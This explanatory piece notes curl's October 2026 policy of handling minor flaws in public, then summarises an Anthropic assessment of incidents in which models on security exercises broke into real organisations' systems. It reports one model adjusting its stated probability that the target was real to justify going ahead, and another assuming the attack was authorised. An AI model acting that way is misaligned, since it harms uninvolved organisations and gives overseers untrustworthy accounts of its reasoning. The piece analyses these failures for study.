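The curl project now treats security reports differently depending on how much harm a flaw could do. Stenberg (2026) announced the policy in October in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. People report minor flaws publicly so that anyone can help assess them. Serious flaws stay private, which makes it harder for attackers to use them before the maintainers have a fix.

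### A model that acted on its own guess

Testing a doubtful command on a copy of one's files is safe only if it really is a copy. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which describes four cases in which its models relied on a similar assumption. The models were working on security exercises and had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access. A setup mistake had connected them to it, and they broke into real organisations' systems.

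Investigators later replayed part of one run and asked the model, Claude Mythos 5, how likely its target was to be real. It answered 5%. Even if that figure had been right, going ahead would have made sense only if harming a real organisation was less than 19 times as bad as failing an exercise. The safe action was to stop and find out whether the target was real. The odds are the same as for the forager's mushroom, except that strangers would suffer the loss.

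When the investigators asked the model why it was going ahead despite the 5%, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less. The question had given it no new evidence about the target, so the model was changing its estimate to fit the action instead of using the estimate to decide whether to act.

The 5% was also hard to justify. When the investigators showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgment in its written reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and uses "recklessness" for the willingness to pursue a task despite possible harm. In July it said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It now thinks that explanation relied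 too much on what the models said they believed.

A better estimate wouldn't have been enough to prevent the harm. At one point in the replay, stronger evidence that the system was real led the model to acknowledge that possibility about 88% of the time, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It mostly stopped only when told unambiguously that the system was real. That test is far too strict, since even a small chance of harming a real organisation was a good reason to check. Anthropic cautions that the model's answers varied with the wording of the questions, so the 5% isn't a precise measure of what it believed.

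Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It almost never questioned this assumption. When investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it became much less likely to continue.
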